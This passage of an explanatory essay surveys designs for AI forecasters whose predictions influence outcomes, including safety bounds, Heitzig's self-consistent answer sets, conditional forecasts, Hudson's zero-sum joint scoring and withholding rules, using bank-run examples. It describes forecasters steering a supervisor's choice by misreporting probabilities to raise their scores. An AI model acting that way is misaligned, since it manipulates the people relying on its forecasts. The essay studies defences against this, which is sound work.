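The developer supplies a fixed dataset and gets back a table of consequences, plus a choice made by a written rule. Training then no longer rewards steering, and people can inspect how a fixed point is selected. Readers still react to what the newspaper prints, and the results of those reactions may enter a larger dataset for a later training run, so the retraining loop can continue across runs.

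### What the safety argument assumes

Even without a reward for steering, training might still produce a predictor that steers by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Among untrained predictors with about the same training penalty, some share would be dangerous once in use. If R is the largest such share at any level of penalty, and C is the most that training can multiply the share, the probability is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a million and C were ten, the probability would be at most one in 100,000.

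The bound follows in a few lines from these definitions, so the dispute is about whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could do lasting damage only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 replies to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They use this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their argument doesn't rely on independence. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice.

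The argument fits some self-fulfilling forecasts badly because they may need only one error. One wrong figure in a newspaper could start a bank run, while a plot to take over an institution might need thousands of coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes from their guarantee, along with misuse by people and deployments where several such predictors interact. They also leave open whether the dataset contains enough information for even an ideal reasoner to recognise a hazard.

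The 2026 paper specifies what the sorting of records must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. The design also excludes starting from an existing language model, which may already have learned human goals from its training text. The safety argument therefore doesn't cover a general model that a company trains further on resolved questions, even though the company has followed part of the design.

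### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. He worries about the choice among several correct answers, because a capable system could learn to use that choice. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct, though 0.8 is unstable. The system's choice among these numbers affects the company, and the reasons for that choice don't come from the founder's question.

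He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, with no choice about which set to report. An obvious requirement is that the event's probability after the announcement lie inside the announced set, but several sets can meet it. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both do, so the system would again have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets the requirement but is useless as a forecast.

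Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who hears "10% to 20%" may decide to act as if the answer were 12%. Write f(C) for the event's probability if readers act on the set C. A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers act on some part of it:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

The empty set is a subset of every set, and f of the empty set is the baseline, the probability when the system gives no answer. Every strongly self-consistent set therefore contains the baseline.

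The right-hand side of the equation defines an operator that maps each set to the set of reactions to its parts. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging the input never removes anything from the output. For operators with this property, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that some sets map to themselves and that one of these lies inside all the others. Heitzig's system reports that smallest set, the least fixed point. The theorem holds even if the reaction function is not continuous.

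A program computes the answer by starting with the empty set and applying the operator repeatedly. In a detailed version of the founder's example, Heitzig sets the baseline at 0.4 and assumes that a vague answer unsettles people and pulls the outcome towards 0.4. The first step gives 0.4, and later steps add about 0.31, 0.27 and lower values. The final answer is everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few isolated points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because someone who starts from the baseline and keeps correcting the forecast would never reach them.

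### The interval for the bank

A set with scattered points is awkward to print in a newspaper, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. He proves that the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. The proof requires that the reaction function be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises (the monotonicity assumption). It also requires that announcing a range never produce a probability outside the range of reactions to the single numbers in it.

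Suppose the bank's baseline chance of a run is 20%. Repeatedly correcting the forecast from there leads to 10%, so the newspaper publishes "10% to 20%". If the condition on ranges holds, the chance of a run after publication is between 10% and 15.8%, which is within the published range.

The bank-run function slightly violates the monotonicity assumption, because the chance of a run falls from 8.1% to about 8.09% as the forecast rises from zero to about 0.7%. This doesn't affect the calculation, which uses only forecasts from 10% to 20%, where the function rises throughout.

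The interval can be much wider for other baselines:

| Baseline | Published interval | Chance of a run after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% only | 10% |
| 20% | 10% to 20% | 10% to 15.8% |
| 59% | 10% to 59% | 10% to 58.8% |
| 61% | 61% to 90% | 61.2% to 90% |

At a baseline of 20%, the answer doesn't tell a depositor who would withdraw if the risk were above 15% whether to withdraw. At 59%, the answer is an interval covering nearly half the scale. If the system misestimates that baseline as 61%, it gives an interval that doesn't overlap the correct one. An estimation error can therefore still determine whether the bank stays safe or fails, even though the system no longer chooses between those outcomes.

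Heitzig offers an even-handed alternative that must also include every single-number forecast that would be correct. For the bank, this produces a range of 10% to 90% at all four baselines. It avoids the jump near 60% but gives depositors very little information.

An interval can be wider than necessary even when only one point forecast is correct. On the road where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the baseline-to-equilibrium result doesn't apply because f is decreasing. A smallest self-consistent interval still exists, and if reactions to ranges follow the same condition as before, it runs from 45% to 90%. A forecaster allowed to give one number could have published 60% and been exactly right.

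This design needs an estimate of how people would react to every possible answer, including ranges that nobody has ever published. Heitzig lists estimating those reactions as an open problem, because outcomes show only how people reacted to the answer they saw. A rule determines the set of answers that the forecaster gives, which removes the opportunity to favour one correct answer for its effects. Someone still has to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, and readers will still act on whichever they see.

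### Forecasts that depend on the response

A forecaster can also give a separate probability for each way people might respond, which avoids having to predict their response. Boeken and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which policy makers impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50%. Infections are low with distancing and high without it, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is right whatever the policy makers do.

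Forecasting the outcome for each possible response works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a designer knows only which things can affect which, this condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. Under this condition, retraining also causes less trouble, because for responses that people actually choose, the system is learning a target that doesn't change when its forecasts do.

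The condition is easier to meet for one decision-maker than for a crowd. A newspaper could forecast a bank run separately for the cases where the government does and doesn't guarantee all deposits. Without the guarantee, depositors would still react to the forecast, so the bank-run function and its three fixed points would remain. To separate the forecast from the outcome completely, the newspaper would have to condition on what the depositors do, which is what it wants to predict.

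Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new way to steer decisions. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example by Othman and Sandholm, which can be applied to a bank rescue. A supervisor will choose a merger or an emergency loan, whichever has the higher forecast chance of saving the bank. The true chances are 50% for the merger and 25% for the loan. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the supervisor chooses the merger, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.5. If it reports 20% for the merger but still 25% for the loan, the supervisor chooses the loan, and the forecaster's expected score rises to 0.625. Nobody tests the false merger forecast, because the merger doesn't happen.

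In one of the two repairs that Boeken and colleagues give, the supervisor rewards the forecaster mainly for results, for instance with one unit if the bank survives and nothing if it fails, and adds a small bonus for accuracy. If the supervisor knows that the options' chances of success differ by more than 0.2, a bonus of at most 0.2 can never make it worthwhile for the forecaster to bring about the worse choice. The forecaster still seeks an outcome, but it is the one the supervisor wants. The supervisor must be able to state that aim as a number, which is easy for a bank's survival and hard for most public questions.

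The other repair pays for accuracy alone and gives no credit for predictability. Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast p for n similar banks, and a share s of them have runs. The penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The first term measures the gap between the forecast and the observed share. Chance makes that gap larger on average even for a perfect forecast, and the second term corrects for this. For the bank-run function, the average penalty is about 0.003 for a forecast of 100% and zero for 10%, 60% or 90%. The ordinary quadratic score would have favoured 100%. This penalty gives the forecaster no incentive to make runs more predictable or to prefer one correct forecast to another.

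The calculation needs at least two comparable cases for every response that occurs, and a single presidential election provides only one. It also treats the cases as independent, which would be a poor assumption if a run on one bank frightened the customers of the next. The published figure still influences depositors as much as before. All three correct forecasts receive the same score, so the penalty does nothing to protect the bank from a forecast of 90%.

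### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the incentive to steer the supervisor's choice by scoring at least two forecasters against each other. Each forecaster receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. If one forecaster steers the supervisor to an easier question, the others get the same easier question, so it gains no advantage. GRPO training weakens steering for a similar reason, because it compares several answers on the same outcome.

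In the rescue example, suppose the supervisor believes the more favourable report for each option and chooses the option with the highest figure. If both forecasters are honest, the supervisor chooses the merger and each forecaster gets zero. If the first forecaster instead reports 20% for the merger, the supervisor still chooses it because the second reports 50%. The first forecaster's expected score is 0.32 against its rival's 0.5, so it loses 0.18. If both reported 20%, the supervisor would choose the loan and both would get zero, but either could gain 0.18 by switching to the honest 50%.

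Hudson proves that with this scoring and this way of choosing, in every equilibrium the supervisor chooses the best option and the forecast for it is honest. Forecasters also have no reason to lie about the options that the supervisor rejects, although the scoring may not penalize small errors in those forecasts. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that has these properties and treats all outcomes alike must be zero-sum, so a developer is unlikely to arrive at such a rule by accident.

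The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose the second forecaster honestly reports its mistaken belief that the loan has a 60% chance of success. The supervisor trusts the more favourable report and chooses the loan. The first forecaster knows the real figure is 25%, and it gains 0.245 from its rival's mistake. It could get the supervisor to choose the merger, the better option, only by exaggerating the merger's chances, which would lower its own score. Two copies of one model would avoid this disagreement, but they would probably share the same errors, and competition doesn't penalize an error that both make.

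Hudson tested the method in a toy simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at the same time. When models competed under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. In a second test, competition between two slightly different versions of one model also removed steering the model had already learned, and did so faster than training without any reward for influence. Hudson names more realistic tests as the next step.

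The list of options must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose but doesn't specify the meal. The forecaster could still influence what the professor orders, perhaps by predicting a bad lunch so that the professor buys something cheap. Finer options leave less room for this. They also make the list longer, though a search that repeatedly halves it needs only ten comparisons for 1,024 options. But the method still requires one decision-maker who commits to a rule for using the forecasts, and thousands of depositors reading a newspaper have made no such commitment.

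### Deciding what to release

An operator can limit incidental effects by withholding some forecasts. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, a program queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without publication of the forecast. If publication would raise that probability by more than a set limit, the program returns "noprediction". LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a recipe would yield a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the user gets no number.

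Suppose the bank's baseline is 20%, or odds of 0.25 to 1, and the limit allows publication to multiply the odds by at most 1.5. The program withholds a forecast of 90%, because publishing it would raise the odds to 9 to 1, which is 36 times the baseline. It also withholds a forecast of 60%, which would multiply the odds by six. It allows a forecast of 10%, because publishing it lowers the odds.

A check on each forecast can miss effects that build up gradually. If ten successive articles each multiplied the odds by 1.2 and the effects compounded, every article would pass, but the chance of a run would rise from 20% to about 61%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and say a real deployment would need to relate the limit on each release to a limit on the total effect.

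Readers may also learn from a withheld forecast. If a newspaper covers 100 banks and withholds only the five alarming forecasts, depositors who understand the policy will know exactly which banks to fear. If it also withholds 19 of the 95 harmless forecasts at random, only about one in five of the missing forecasts is alarming, but readers lose the useful information in those 19. An estimate of the harm from publishing nothing has to include what people will infer from the missing forecast. Bengio and colleagues' rule also depends on publishing nothing being the cautious option, which it would not be for a forecast that warned people to leave a flood plain.

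Publishing a forecast later reduces its influence because people have less time to act on it. In the job-cuts example with 90% reach, a forecast that came out after three quarters of its readers had fixed their plans would have a response slope of 0.18 instead of 0.72. The energy shock would then raise job cuts by about 3.7 points instead of 10.7. Boeken and colleagues mention a COVID-19 project that forecast only short periods, in which new public-health measures were unlikely to have much effect. But people can't use a forecast to prepare if they have no time to act on it.

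Publishing broad ranges instead of exact figures can make a forecast's effect more sensitive to small changes in the estimate near a boundary between ranges. Suppose the newspaper prints only "under 50%" or "50% or more", and depositors treat these as 25% and 75%. The chance of a run becomes about 20% after the first label and 77% after the second, so both labels come true. If the system's estimate moves from 49% to 51%, the printed label changes and the chance of a run jumps by 57 points. If the newspaper printed exact figures, the same change in the estimate would move the chance of a run by about 2.5 points. Heitzig's intervals differ from these labels because their calculation accounts for the reaction to the range.

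Each of these measures moves a choice from the forecaster to people. The operator decides which harms count, how much added risk is acceptable and how long to wait. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest running a second copy of the system to check whether an answer would break a rule such as "do not influence elections", but a person has to write that rule. A strict rule would block almost any forecast that voters might read, so allowing more forecasts would require someone to judge how much influence is too much.

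The bank and most of its customers prefer the 10% forecast, but an investor who has bet against the bank prefers 90%, and a customer with uninsured savings may want any warning as early as possible. A withholding rule that favours the bank could leave that customer with a loss. An audit can show which rule the newspaper followed, but not whose interests the rule should serve. If a rival newspaper prints 90% for the same bank, depositors will read that figure whatever the first newspaper decides.
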